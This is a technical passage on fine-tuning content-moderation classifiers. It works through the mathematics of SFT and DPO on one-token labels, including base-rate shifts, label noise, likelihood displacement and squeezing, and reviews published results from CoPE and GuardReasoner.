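CoPE, the moderation model from Chakrabarti and colleagues, uses a more systematic version of this remedy. Its training data include the same post several times under different policies, with different labels where the policies require them. A model that judges by the post's wording alone will get some of these copies wrong.

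To build the data, the team wrote a moderately strict policy for each of seven harm areas, then four more versions ranging from very permissive to very strict. In some areas, the team also made three to five small changes to each version, such as removing one group from the list of protected groups. This gave about 15 to 25 policies in each of those areas. The team labelled the posts with an automated tool and, as described earlier, reviewed only the mismatches. It then used LoRA to train Gemma 2 9B to output a single token, 0 or 1.

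The test used posts and policy variations that the team had kept out of the training data. The F1 scores for five of the areas were:

| Harm area | CoPE | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91% | 87% | 73% |
| Toxic speech | 90% | 75% | 49% |
| Sexual content | 89% | 82% | 64% |
| Self-harm | 88% | 88% | 70% |
| Harassment | 73% | 30% | 50% |

These are good results for a model of this size, and they suggest that SFT can work well when the policies are clear and the labels consistent. The paper doesn't compare CoPE with Gemma 2 9B before training or after ordinary SFT on one policy per area, so the effect of the contradictory examples is unclear. The team that developed CoPE also produced most of the test labels. On Ethos, an outside hate-speech benchmark, CoPE and GPT-4o both scored 84%.

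The team also used only English text, yes-or-no labels and unambiguous policies, and left out rules that depend on an author's intentions or on information outside the text. Classifying the community-centre post depends on both, so CoPE's results are weak evidence about cases like it. Harassment had the lowest score of the five areas, and Chakrabarti and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was inconsistent data or the difficulty of the task.

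### Memorised labels

Wrong labels have more influence as training goes on. Suppose 40 of 1,000 posts have a wrong label, and the model has learned the rule well enough to give the recorded label a probability of 0.95 on the 960 correct posts and 0.01 on the other 40. The correct posts push the model with a total force of 48 (960 × 0.05) and the mislabelled ones with 39.6 (40 × 0.99), so 4% of the data supplies 45% of the push, and that share pushes the model away from the rule. Focal loss makes this much worse because it gives more weight to any post whose recorded label has a low probability, whether the post is hard or mislabelled. With γ = 2, the 40 wrong labels would supply about 99% of the push.

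Rare classes are especially vulnerable to labeling errors. If annotators wrongly mark 1% of the 800 posts with no violation as incitement, the incitement class gains eight wrong labels alongside its 50 correct ones, so 14% of its labels are wrong. Class weights then multiply the loss on each of those eight posts by 20.

This also makes the errors cheap to find, because a second annotator can check all 58 posts for less than 6% of the cost of relabelling the whole set. That check will miss incitement posts that annotators marked as harmless, but the earlier check of always-wrong items can catch some of them.

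Stopping training early takes even less effort. Models usually learn common patterns before they memorise exceptions, so training for fewer epochs gives them less time to memorise wrong labels. But correctly labelled posts of a rare kind are also exceptions, and their loss is still high late in training. Early stopping therefore tends to leave the model worse at some of the rare cases the team wanted to improve.

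### One label after a long rationale

If the target is a 150-token rationale followed by the label, the label is one of 151 tokens, or 0.7% of the terms in the loss, but its share of the total loss is usually different. For example, if the rationale tokens average a loss of 0.3 and the label has a loss of 2.30, the label contributes about 5% of the total. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) found that most tokens in long rationales have a low loss after SFT and that a small share with a high loss provides most of the training signal. An uncertain label could be one of these high-loss tokens.

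Often, though, the rationale already determines the label. During SFT, the model reads the reference rationale first, so "incitement" is easy to predict and the label contributes almost no gradient. In production, the model writes its own rationale. If it writes that members are arranging a rehearsal, "no violation" is just as easy to predict. SFT gave the rationale tokens that decide the label no more weight than the routine tokens around them.

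A team can multiply the loss on the label token. A factor of 30 would raise the token's share of the total weight from 0.7% to about 17%. *Rethinking Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Shi, Kou and colleagues, 2025) shifts weight to the answer in two stages, training first on the whole output, with markers around the rationale and the answer, and then on the answer alone. The first stage is necessary because training only on the answer damages the format. On one set of mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B followed the required format 59% of the time after answer-only training, compared with nearly 100% after ordinary SFT with the same markers.

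The evidence that this would help a classifier is weak. The second stage raised a combined score for accuracy and format by about 4 points on Qwen3-8B and 5 on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with one-stage training on the same marked data. Most of that gain came from a single mathematics dataset, and some of it may come from the extra training. On OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science test and the closest of the four datasets to classification, the second stage raised the scores of two models and lowered those of three.

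*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* finds the decisive tokens in a rationale by replacing a token with an alternative and checking whether the final answer is still correct. If the answer becomes wrong, the token is critical, and training concentrates on these critical tokens. This suits the community-centre post better than giving the label more weight, since the word that matters might be "attack" or "rehearsal" halfway through the rationale. The method requires many additional model outputs for every training example. It also still trains on reference rationales, whereas in production the model has to continue from its own partial rationale.

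## What DPO optimises when the answer is a class label

DPO trains on preference pairs, each with a better and a worse output. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for tasks like dialogue and summarisation, where people find it easier to compare two answers than to write a perfect one. The same loss has some less obvious properties when the outputs are one-token labels.

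### From a reward to a loss

The derivation starts from reinforcement learning. Suppose a function *r*(*x*, *y*) gives a reward to each output *y* for a prompt *x*. Training looks for the model π that maximises

average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref).

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(*y*|*x*)/π_ref(*y*|*x*)) over the model's own outputs. It is zero when the model matches the reference model and grows as the model differs more from it, so β sets how strongly that difference is penalised.

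For any reward, this problem has an exact solution:

π*(*y*|*x*) = π_ref(*y*|*x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*),

where *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities sum to 1. For the community-centre post, the reference gives "no violation", "derogatory" and "incitement" probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose "incitement" earns a reward of 3 and the other labels earn 0. With β = 1, the probability of "incitement" rises to 69%. With β = 3, it rises only to 23%.

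For long texts, nobody can compute *Z*(*x*), because it is a sum over every possible output. DPO avoids the problem by solving the equation for the reward:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = β log(π*(*y*|*x*)/π_ref(*y*|*x*)) + β log *Z*(*x*).

The next step needs an assumption about how rewards produce preferences. The Bradley-Terry model says that people choose output *y_w* over output *y_l* with probability σ(*r*(*x*, *y_w*) − *r*(*x*, *y_l*)), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Both rewards contain the same β log *Z*(*x*), so it cancels in the difference. What remains depends only on probabilities that the two models can compute. Taking the negative logarithm gives the DPO loss for one pair:

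−log σ(β [log(π(*y_w*|*x*)/π_ref(*y_w*|*x*)) − log(π(*y_l*|*x*)/π_ref(*y_l*|*x*))]).

Training therefore needs no separate reward model and no sampling. For a pair of class labels, the Bradley-Terry assumption imposes no restriction, since any rate of agreement between 0 and 1 corresponds to some difference in reward.

### Two labels of one token each

Let *m* be the log-odds of the chosen label against the rejected one, and *m*_ref the same quantity under the reference model. The loss becomes

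−log σ(β(*m* − *m*_ref)).

The DPO loss depends only on how far *m*, the model's log-odds of the correct label over the rejected one, has moved from its value under the reference model. With two labels, the SFT loss is −log σ(*m*), so the two losses are identical when β = 1 and the reference gives both labels the same probability. Otherwise, DPO subtracts the reference's log-odds from *m* and multiplies the difference by β before applying the same loss.

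The results below on example weights, base rates, noisy labels and third labels are derived from this formula, not from experiments. They assume one-token labels and a shared prompt within each pair. The base-rate result also assumes that the model can learn only a single shift shared by all posts, and the noisy-label result assumes that training reaches its optimum.

### Hard posts start with the same weight as easy ones

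The slope of the loss with respect to *m* has size βσ(−β(*m* − *m*_ref)). DPO training normally starts from a copy of the reference model, so at the first step *m* equals *m*_ref and every pair gets a weight of β/2, whether the reference model gave the correct label a probability of 99% or 1%. SFT weights each post by one minus the correct label's probability.

Rafailov and colleagues correctly describe the DPO weight as higher when the reward estimate is wrong. This estimate is the model's implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), which is zero for every output at the start of training, so all pairs begin with the same weight. A pair's weight falls as training raises the implicit reward of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and rises only if training does the opposite.

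Suppose β is 1 and the reference gives the correct one of two labels a probability of 1%, so that its log-odds are −4.6.

| Gain in log-odds | Correct label's probability | DPO loss | DPO weight | SFT loss | SFT weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.69 | 0.50 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 17% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.78 | 0.83 |
| 4.6 | 50% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

After a gain of 3, the DPO loss is close to zero, and its push toward the correct label has dropped to a tenth of its initial size. But the model still outputs the wrong label five times in six if it samples, and always if it takes the most probable label. An easy post that started with a 95% probability on the correct label reaches the same low loss with the same gain, although it needed no correction.

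*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) found this pattern in open-ended answers. It measures ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the chosen output a higher probability than the rejected one. It proves that the model ranks a pair correctly exactly when its DPO loss is at most −log σ(β*c*), where *c* is the reference model's log-odds in favour of the *rejected* output. For the post in the table, *c* is 4.6, so the loss must be at most 0.01.

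They then trained three language models on a public dataset of paired answers. In a run with Pythia 2.8B, the loss dropped steadily, but by the time validation loss was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Most of the drop in loss came from widening the gap on pairs that were already ranked correctly. Published models also ranked many pairs wrongly. Zephyr-7B-DPO ranked 42% of one dataset's pairs correctly, although perfect optimisation would have given about 99% at a typical β. Part of that shortfall comes from length, because a longer answer has a lower total probability and people often choose the longer one. Adjusting for length raised the share ranked correctly to 54%.

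Ranking accuracy differs from reward accuracy, which counts a pair as correct if its log-odds have improved on the reference model's, even if the wrong label is still more likely. After the gain of 3 in the table, reward accuracy is 100% and ranking accuracy is 0%. A team that tracks only the loss and reward accuracy would conclude that training had worked. Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality for open-ended answers, because late in training it can rise while the generated text gets worse. For a classifier that chooses between two labels, however, ranking accuracy is the same as classification accuracy.

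Two later papers, *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025), attribute the problem to the gradient, which they claim is weak for pairs that the reference ranks wrongly. This is false at the start of training, when their own formulas give every pair the same weight, but true by the time the ranking is about to flip. With β = 1, the weight at that point is 0.14 for the community-centre post, counting only "incitement" and "no violation", and 0.01 for the post that started at 1%. Posts that the reference gets badly wrong therefore start with the same weight as any other but lose most of it before they are corrected.

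The problem Chen and colleagues found may be less severe for one-token labels. The total log-probabilities of two long answers can differ by tens of units, whereas a label at 1% trails one at 99% by only 4.6. The hard pairs in their data were much longer than the easy ones. A small β also helps, because DPO's push toward the preferred label then fades more slowly. But if the output includes a rationale, the answers are long again and the problem returns.

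### Base rates count twice

Suppose the platform's task had only two labels, with "incitement" correct for 5% of posts and "other" for 95%. A team makes one preference pair from each post in a random sample, with the correct label as the chosen response, so 5% of the pairs favour "incitement" and 95% favour "other".

Suppose the reference is already calibrated, and the model can learn nothing except a shift *b* that it adds to every post's log-odds of "incitement". The average loss is

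−0.05 log σ(β*b*) − 0.95 log σ(−β*b*),

and it is lowest when σ(β*b*) = 0.05, which means *b* = log(0.05/0.95)/β. With β = 1, this is −2.9. A post that had a 5% probability of incitement now gets 0.3%. With β = 0.1, the optimal shift is −29, and the model would never output "incitement" for any realistic post.

SFT on the same posts would leave the reference unchanged, since the best shift for a calibrated model is zero. DPO subtracts the reference's log-odds before computing the loss, so it applies the 5% on top of a reference that already includes it.

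Real models can learn more than a single shift shared by all posts. If a model learns to separate the two classes, most of the change comes from the posts' own features, and the shared shift matters less. But DPO pushes the shared log-odds toward the common class from the first step. Every pair starts with weight β/2, so the average push is β/2 × (0.05 − 0.95) = −0.45β, while the SFT pushes on a calibrated model cancel out. A shared shift is also easy to learn, whereas the model hasn't yet learned to use the features of hard posts.

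Using equal numbers of pairs in each direction makes the optimal shift zero. It also preserves the reference's base rate, because the final log-odds are the reference's plus whatever DPO adds. After SFT on balanced data, the probabilities need the correction for resampling described earlier. To check for a shift, the team can run the model and the reference on a random sample of the platform's posts and average the change in log-odds.

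*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives a related example with a one-parameter model and three possible outputs, whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The model initially chose each output equally often, for an average reward of 1. When some pairs were compared more often than others, DPO lowered the average to 0.9 and made the best output the least likely. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO raised the average to 1.17. This toy problem shows that the mix of pairs can reverse a ranking when the model is too limited to fit them all.

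### Noisy labels become near certainty

Suppose that 90% of annotators would label a kind of post "derogatory" and 10% "no violation", and that the training pairs include both opinions in those proportions. SFT reaches its optimum when the model gives "derogatory" a probability of 90%. For DPO, Chen and colleagues give the odds at the optimum as

reference odds × (α/(1 − α))^(1/β),

where α is the share of annotators who prefer the chosen output. If the reference gives the labels equal probabilities and β is 0.1, the odds are 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion to 1. A 60–40 split, which is close to a coin toss, becomes 98%. The formula isn't specific to noise, but this consequence matters for classifiers because people use their probabilities to set thresholds.

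The reference can also cause double counting. With β = 1 and a reference that gives both labels equal probability, DPO reproduces the 90%. If SFT on the same labels has already brought the reference to 90%, DPO multiplies the odds by nine again, giving nearly 99%.

Annotator disagreement also affects when Yang and colleagues' main result applies. They prove that DPO and the original reinforcement learning objective are equivalent only if the reference's log-odds for the preferred output exceed −(the difference in reward)/β for every pair. Otherwise, the ideal model gives the rejected output at least as much probability as the preferred one. If 90% of annotators agree, the difference in reward is log 9, or 2.2. With two labels and β = 1, the condition fails for any post where the reference gives the correct label less than 10% probability. At β = 0.1, it fails only if that probability is below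 about one in 3.5 billion. If every annotator would choose the same label, the difference is infinite and the condition always holds, but training would need to run forever to reach the optimum.

Annotation mistakes have less influence on DPO than on SFT at first. In the earlier example of 40 wrong labels among 1,000, the wrong labels supplied 45% of the push on a well-trained SFT model. If DPO starts from that model, it initially gives every pair the same weight, so the wrong labels supply 4% of the push, matching their share of the data. The advantage shrinks as the correct pairs improve and lose weight. With β = 1, if the correct pairs gain 3 and the mislabelled ones haven't moved, the 40 wrong labels supply about 30%.

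Several variants of DPO correct for flipped labels. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) keeps full weight on comparisons that agree with the model and corrects only those that contradict it. In simulations with a linear model, it was the most accurate of the methods tested when 20% or 30% of labels were flipped. With clean labels, its relative error was 0.178, compared with 0.162 for ordinary DPO and 0.445 for rDPO, which assumes a fixed rate of flips. On hard cases, a correct label also contradicts the model whenever the model gets the post wrong, so a method like this could suppress the examples the team most needs the model to learn from. Checking the labels by hand avoids this risk.

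### Choosing beta

The same setting controls all three effects, and they pull in different directions.

| | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss at which a label that started at 1% reaches 50% | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| Push at that point, as a share of its initial size | 2% | 18% | 77% |
| Optimal shared shift when 5% of pairs favour the rare label | −2.9 | −5.9 | −29 |
| Optimal probability with 90% agreement and an even reference | 90% | 98.8% | over 99.99% |
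| The same with 60% agreement | 60% | 69% | 98% |

In the first two rows, a small β is better for hard cases because the push lasts long enough to change the label. The other rows show that a small β also distorts base rates and worsens calibration. Balanced pairs and clean labels prevent most of this harm, so a small β is safest when the team already has both.

Training usually stops well before these optima, so the number of steps and the learning rate limit the change more than β does. A shift of −29 therefore indicates the direction of the change more than its likely size. β also multiplies the gradient, but the usual optimiser, Adam, rescales gradients and removes most of that effect when DPO is the only loss.

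Values of β chosen for chat models don't transfer directly to class labels. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, used β = 0.01 for instruction following, and others often use 0.1. In chat training, the loss sums log-probabilities over a whole answer. If every token of a 182-token answer gains 0.1 in log-probability relative to the rejected answer, the total gain is about 18, which at β = 0.1 reduces the weight on that pair's gradient to about 28% of its starting value. A single label token would have to gain 18 to have the same effect. The same β therefore restrains a label much less than an answer, and a team should test larger values than the chat literature suggests.

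### The probability can go to a third label

With more than two labels, the log-odds of one pair don't determine the output. Suppose the reference model's predictions reflect only the platform's base rates, so it gives an incitement post 5% for "incitement", 80% for "no violation" and 15% for "derogatory". In the preference pair, "incitement" is chosen and "no violation" is rejected. If training changes the probabilities to 4%, 2% and 94% respectively, "incitement" becomes twice as likely as "no violation", but the most likely label is "derogatory".

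The odds of "incitement" against "no violation" have risen from 1:16 to 2:1. With β = 1, the DPO loss drops from 0.69 to 0.03, and the pair counts as correct on both reward accuracy and ranking accuracy. But the probability of the chosen label, "incitement", has fallen, which would have raised the SFT loss from 3.00 to 3.22. The model now outputs "derogatory".

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use "likelihood displacement" to mean a drop in the chosen output's probability during preference training. They call it benign when the probability moves to an equally good output and catastrophic when it moves to a much worse one. To test whether long answers cause the drop, they trained models on one-token answers to a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No"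 dropped from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and versions of "Yes" became more likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to 0.03, but it moved to other spellings of "yes". These figures show the largest drop at any point in training, averaged over ten runs.

The DPO gradient doesn't directly push the model towards this. It raises the chosen label's logit and lowers the rejected label's by equal amounts, and leaves the others unchanged. If training could apply that change to the logits of the 5–80–15 post until the odds of the chosen label over the rejected one reached 2 to 1, the probabilities would become 49%, 25% and 26%. The DPO loss would be the same as for 4%, 2% and 94%, where the odds are also 2 to 1.

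The difference comes from how a language model computes its logits. A token's logit is the inner product of that token's vector and the hidden state, which is the vector that represents the prompt. To widen the gap between two labels, training moves the hidden state along the difference between their vectors, which also raises the logit of any other token whose vector points the same way. Razin and colleagues prove that displacement is stronger when the two tokens' vectors are similar, and when the vectors of other likely tokens align with the difference. For example, the vector for "incitement" minus the vector for "no violation" might have a large component that represents "violation", so moving along it would also raise the logit of "derogatory".

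A classifier has some protection against this. If it applies softmax to the label tokens alone, probability that moves to another spelling has no effect on the verdict. With only two labels, displacement is then impossible, because any probability one label loses goes to the other. With three or more, the team should log the average probability of every label on posts of each class, along with the chosen label's log-probability. Including pairs that reject "derogatory" as well as pairs that reject "no violation" would also let the loss partly constrain the third label.

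### Rationales give the loss more ways to fall

If the output is a rationale followed by a label, the DPO loss sums the change in log-probability over all the tokens. Suppose the log-probability of each of 150 rationale tokens rises by 0.1 relative to its counterpart in the rejected output. The total gain is 15, and with β = 0.1 the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.20, even if the probability of the label after each rationale hasn't changed. In that case, the model may have learned a style of writing without learning anything about incitement.

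The single-prompt experiments depend only on the similarity of tokens, but for longer outputs the similarity of the whole texts matters. Razin and colleagues measure it with the CHES score, which is the inner product of the two outputs' summed hidden states minus the squared norm of the chosen output's sum. On a public preference dataset, the chosen answers lost more probability in groups of pairs with higher CHES scores, while edit distance didn't predict the losses.

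They also used DPO to train models to refuse unsafe requests. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers in the pair were refusals. Training lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised the refusal rate instead. A classifier trained on pairs of similar rationales that both end in "incitement" could show the same kind of drop in how often it gives that label.

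*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes a second mechanism, the squeezing effect. When training pushes down a token that already has a low probability, softmax moves probability from most other tokens to the one that was already most likely. Suppose a rationale for the community-centre post has reached "they are planning a", and the next word is "rehearsal" with probability 0.70, "attack" with 0.25 and "party" with 0.05. The rejected rationale says "party". One large gradient step against "party", of size 2 on the logits, changes the probabilities to 0.87, 0.13 and 0.002. "Rehearsal" gains 17 percentage points, most of them from "attack".

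Squeezing cancels out when each label is one token and both labels follow the same prompt, because the gradients that raise the chosen label and lower the rejected one contain the same softmax term with opposite signs. When two rationales use different words, the tokens after the first difference follow different text, so the terms no longer match. Squeezing is therefore mainly a problem for classifiers that write rationales, while displacement can also affect those that output only a label.

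Ren and Sutherland trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs. During DPO, the probabilities of the chosen answers, the rejected answers and rephrased versions of both all dropped. To find out where the probability had gone, they logged the most probable token at each position. The total log-probability of those tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs. A team can easily log the same total, and if it rises while the chosen rationale's log-probability drops, the model is becoming more confident in what it already favoured. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) also finds the squeezing effect in models that take images, specifically when the rejected answer is an "easy negative" that the model was unlikely to give.

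To reduce squeezing, Ren and Sutherland first ran SFT on both the chosen and the rejected answers, so that the rejected ones were more probable when DPO began. After four epochs of DPO, the resulting model's answers were preferred to the baseline's in 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude. For a classifier, this would mean teaching the model wrong labels before training it to avoid them, which makes little sense for the label token. Rejected rationales that the model wrote itself are already probable and should cause less squeezing.

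Ren and Sutherland found that the chosen answers lost more probability when SFT had run for longer before DPO. Wang, Cheng and colleagues show a compatible result in theory: SFT can be derived from an objective that penalises moving away from the base model, but the penalty becomes a constant and no longer restrains training. They therefore propose a lower SFT learning rate, which in one case raised the win rate after DPO from 15.6% to 21.5%. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces squeezing to directions in which the loss curves steeply, and changes the optimiser instead.

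### A shift shared by both outputs

Displacement and squeezing are changes in the probabilities of particular outputs. *ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) looked for a change common to all outputs by comparing a model's hidden states before and after preference training. A large part of the difference was the same vector at every position, for different prompts, and for both chosen and rejected answers.

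A preference loss hardly penalises such a shift, because the shift changes the log-probabilities of both answers in a pair by similar amounts. In four runs that failed, adding the shared vector to the original model lowered the log-probability of both answers by 15 to 65 per token but changed the gap between them by at most 2.7. If the vector grows large enough, it makes one token more likely than all the others. Llama-2-7B, trained to rank lists of four answers, put the best answer first in 99.5% of unseen lists, but 96% of the text it generated was degenerate, mostly the fragment "textt" repeated.

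These failures came from a loss that averages log-probabilities per token. Ordinary DPO with β = 0.1 also developed a shared vector, but it was short, and the model's text stayed intact even after three times the usual training. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues attribute this difference to how soon each loss's gradient fades. They set the cutoff at a scaled margin of 5, where the gradient is about 1% of its size at a margin of zero. For answers of 182 tokens, ordinary DPO reaches that cutoff at an unscaled margin of about 0.3 per token, compared with 42 for the loss that failed.

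The same calculation looks worse for labels. For a one-token output with β = 0.1, the log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected labels has to grow by 50 before the gradient fades, which is more than the loss that caused the collapse. Nobody has shown that a classifier collapses this way, and the model could reach a large gap by learning about individual posts instead of shifting all of them. In a classifier, a shared shift would probably appear as one label winning on too many posts. The team can check for a shared shift by averaging the change in each token's logit over a fixed sample of posts. In seven of nine model families, the token that eventually took over had one of the eight largest average changes up to 1,200 steps beforehand.

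### Adding an SFT term

A common fix for falling probabilities is to add the SFT loss on the chosen output to the DPO loss:

DPO loss + λ × (−log π(*y_w*|*x*)).

The idea is older than most of the research on displacement. SLiC-HF and RRHF, two methods from around the same time as DPO, already included such a term (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*).

The SFT term penalises the outcome that DPO alone allows. In the example with 4%, 2% and 94%, the SFT term rises by 0.22. With β = 0.1, the DPO loss falls by only 0.16, so the total loss increases if the SFT weight λ is above 0.71. With β = 1, the DPO loss falls by 0.66, so λ must be above about 3. A λ that is large enough at one β may therefore be too small at another.

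The evidence for the term is mixed, and none of it comes from training a classifier. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, the term prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering the pairs raised the refusal rate more. In *ECHO*, using the term with the per-token loss reduced degenerate text to 2% of samples after extended training. On rejected answers, though, a single token still received 71% of the probability lost by the original model's tokens. Penalising the shared vector directly prevented this more effectively.

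The SFT term also corrects only part of the base-rate shift. Suppose a calibrated reference gives every post a 5% probability of incitement, incitement is the preferred label in 5% of the pairs, β is 0.1 and λ is 1. The best shared shift is then −1.7, compared with −29 under DPO alone, but it still lowers the probability of incitement from 5% to 0.9%. Balanced pairs would remove DPO's contribution to the shift. The SFT term would then need posts in their usual proportions to avoid introducing another shift.

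The SFT term gives hard cases the extra weight that DPO lacks, but it can easily outweigh the DPO term. With two labels, β = 0.1 and λ = 1, a post whose correct label has a probability of 1% initially gets a push of 0.05 from DPO and 0.99 from SFT. At 95%, the two initial pushes are equal. If such a mixture corrects more hard cases than plain DPO, the improvement may come almost entirely from the additional SFT. A fair comparison therefore needs a third run that continues SFT on the same posts without the DPO loss.

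## Building preference pairs from hard and rare cases

In a preference pair for a classifier, the chosen label is the one the annotators gave. The team still has to decide what to reject, where the chosen rationale comes from if there is one, and how many pairs to include from each class.

### What to reject

With two labels, there is only one wrong label to reject. With three, the team can reject a random wrong label or the one that the model rates highest. Suppose training raises the log-odds of "incitement" against the rejected label by 3 for the community-centre post, half by raising the logit for "incitement" and half by lowering the other logit. The probabilities then depend on which label the pair rejects:

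| Rejected label | No violation | Derogatory | Incitement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| No violation | 15% | 34% | 51% |
| Derogatory | 54% | 6% | 40% |

The DPO loss is the same for both pairs, but the verdict changes only when "no violation" is the rejected label. Choosing between the pairs at random would give the less useful one half the time. Even the better pair leaves "derogatory" at 34%, which is another reason to add a pair with "derogatory" as the rejected label.

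If the classifier writes rationales, the team can sample several outputs and use one that ends in a wrong label as the rejected response. *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao et al., 2025) picks one of the model's incorrect outputs at random. This is better than picking a wrong label at random, because the model's most common mistake then appears most often among the rejected responses. For the community-centre post, two-thirds of the wrong outputs would end in "no violation".

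A sampled rationale also contains an error that the model actually makes, such as ignoring the thread. A faulty rationale written by an annotator might be text the model is very unlikely to produce, and lowering the probability of text that is already improbable causes the squeezing effect described earlier.

### Where the chosen output comes from

A classifier that outputs only a label needs only the annotator's label. If the output includes a rationale, an annotator can write one, but this is slow, and the annotator's style will differ from the model's. DPO can then lower its loss by teaching the model that style. Rationales from a stronger model also differ in style, but they may be the only option for posts that the model being trained never gets right.

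Using the model's own correct samples avoids this problem, because the same model writes both outputs. But the team needs at least one correct sample, and getting one for the community-centre post may take more than a few attempts.

A model can also reach the correct label through bad reasoning. For example, it might label a reply "incitement" only because another reply in the thread contains a slur, and choosing that output would reinforce the shortcut. Someone should therefore read some of the chosen rationales. Wrong annotations do more damage because they reverse the pair, so the team chooses the faulty output and rejects the sound one.

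### How many pairs each class contributes

As the previous section showed, DPO shifts the model's predictions on all posts towards whichever label is preferred in more pairs. The team should therefore count the pairs in which "incitement" is preferred to "no violation" and those in which the reverse is true.

Selecting posts with both right and wrong samples changes these counts but may not balance them. Suppose the model gives mixed outputs on 25 of the 50 incitement posts and 75 of the 800 posts with no violation, and confuses only these two labels. "Incitement" is then the chosen label in 25% of the pairs, although it is correct for only 6% of these 850 posts. "No violation" is still chosen three times as often, so the best shared shift is −1.1 with β = 1 and −11 with β = 0.1.

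The team could drop 50 of the 75 pairs, give them less weight, or make three pairs from each incitement post. Three pairs from one post can contain different rationales, but the model would learn less from them than from pairs made from three separate posts.

Making pairs only from missed incitement posts would be worse, because every pair would then prefer "incitement" and the model could keep lowering its loss by making that label more likely for every post. The team also needs pairs that prefer "no violation", ideally from similar posts, such as a real rehearsal notice in an angry thread.

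### Two pairs for the community-centre post

Both pairs below use the same prompt, which contains the policy, the thread and the post.

| Pair | Chosen output | Rejected output |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | Incitement | No violation |
| With rationales | The reply gives a time and place. Earlier replies call for an attack on the group that meets there, so this one helps to organise it. Incitement | The reply gives a time and place. It contains no threat or slur, so it is probably about an event. No violation |

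The label-only pair raises the log-odds of "incitement" but includes no reason for the verdict. The model could learn to associate the label with the thread, with the mention of a time and place, or with the words "Bring what you need". The pair for the real rehearsal notice helps by penalising a model that relies on the time and place alone.

In the second pair, both rationales open with the same sentence. Its tokens have the same probabilities in both outputs, so they cancel out of the DPO loss. The outputs first differ where one rationale discusses the earlier replies and the other discusses whether there are slurs. Training on the pair therefore makes the model more likely to use the thread. The label tokens have little effect because each rationale already makes its label easy to predict.

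Similar outputs focus the loss on the decisive step, but they also increase the risk of likelihood displacement.

### GuardReasoner

GuardReasoner is a family of guard models, classifiers that check the prompts people send to a language model and its responses. Each output contains a rationale and three labels: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response refuses the request.

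Liu, Gao and colleagues started from four public datasets with human labels. They gave GPT-4o each prompt, response and set of correct labels, and had it write the reasoning that leads from the prompt and response to the labels. This produced 127,544 examples with 460,659 reasoning steps. They then ran SFT for three epochs on Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters.

Next, they sampled several outputs per training example from the fine-tuned model and kept the examples with at least one correct and one incorrect output. To find more, they trained three further models on different subsets of the data and added the examples for which those models gave both correct and incorrect outputs. For each example kept, they paired one random correct output with one random incorrect output. Examples that the models always got wrong produced no pairs. This gave about 23,000 pairs for the 1B model,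 14,000 for the 3B and 15,000 for the 8B.

The DPO loss for each pair has a weight of

α = 1 + Norm(*k*_incorr − *k*_corr, γ),

where *k*_incorr and *k*_corr are the numbers of incorrect and correct outputs, and Norm rescales their difference to lie between −γ and γ. With γ = 0.2, the weights run from 0.8 to 1.2. Suppose there are eight outputs and the rescaling is linear. The difference for a mixed example can be at most 6 (seven wrong and one right). An example with six wrong outputs and two right ones has a difference of 4, so its weight is 1 + 0.2 × 4/6 = 1.13. The hardest example counts only 1.5 times as much as the easiest. Under SFT on two labels, a post at 10% counts 18 times as much as one at 95%.

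The ablation gives F1 scores for three stages of training. The first row for each size gives the scores after SFT on the labels alone, using the same four datasets.

| Size | Training | Prompt harm | Response harm | Refusal | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Label-only SFT | 70.74 | 77.99 | 68.10 | 72.28 |
| 1B | Reasoning SFT | 78.57 | 78.46 | 85.99 | 81.01 |
| 1B | Reasoning SFT, then DPO | 77.18 | 79.78 | 88.97 | 81.98 |
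| 3B | Label-only SFT | 78.05 | 66.78 | 73.38 | 72.74 |
| 3B | Reasoning SFT | 80.00 | 79.30 | 86.51 | 81.94 |
| 3B | Reasoning SFT, then DPO | 80.80 | 80.75 | 86.28 | 82.61 |
| 8B | Label-only SFT | 66.13 | 79.75 | 56.57 | 67.48 |
| 8B | Reasoning SFT | 80.35 | 80.03 | 89.64 | 83.34 |
| 8B | Reasoning SFT, then DPO | 81.09 | 80.97 | 90.06 | 84.04 |

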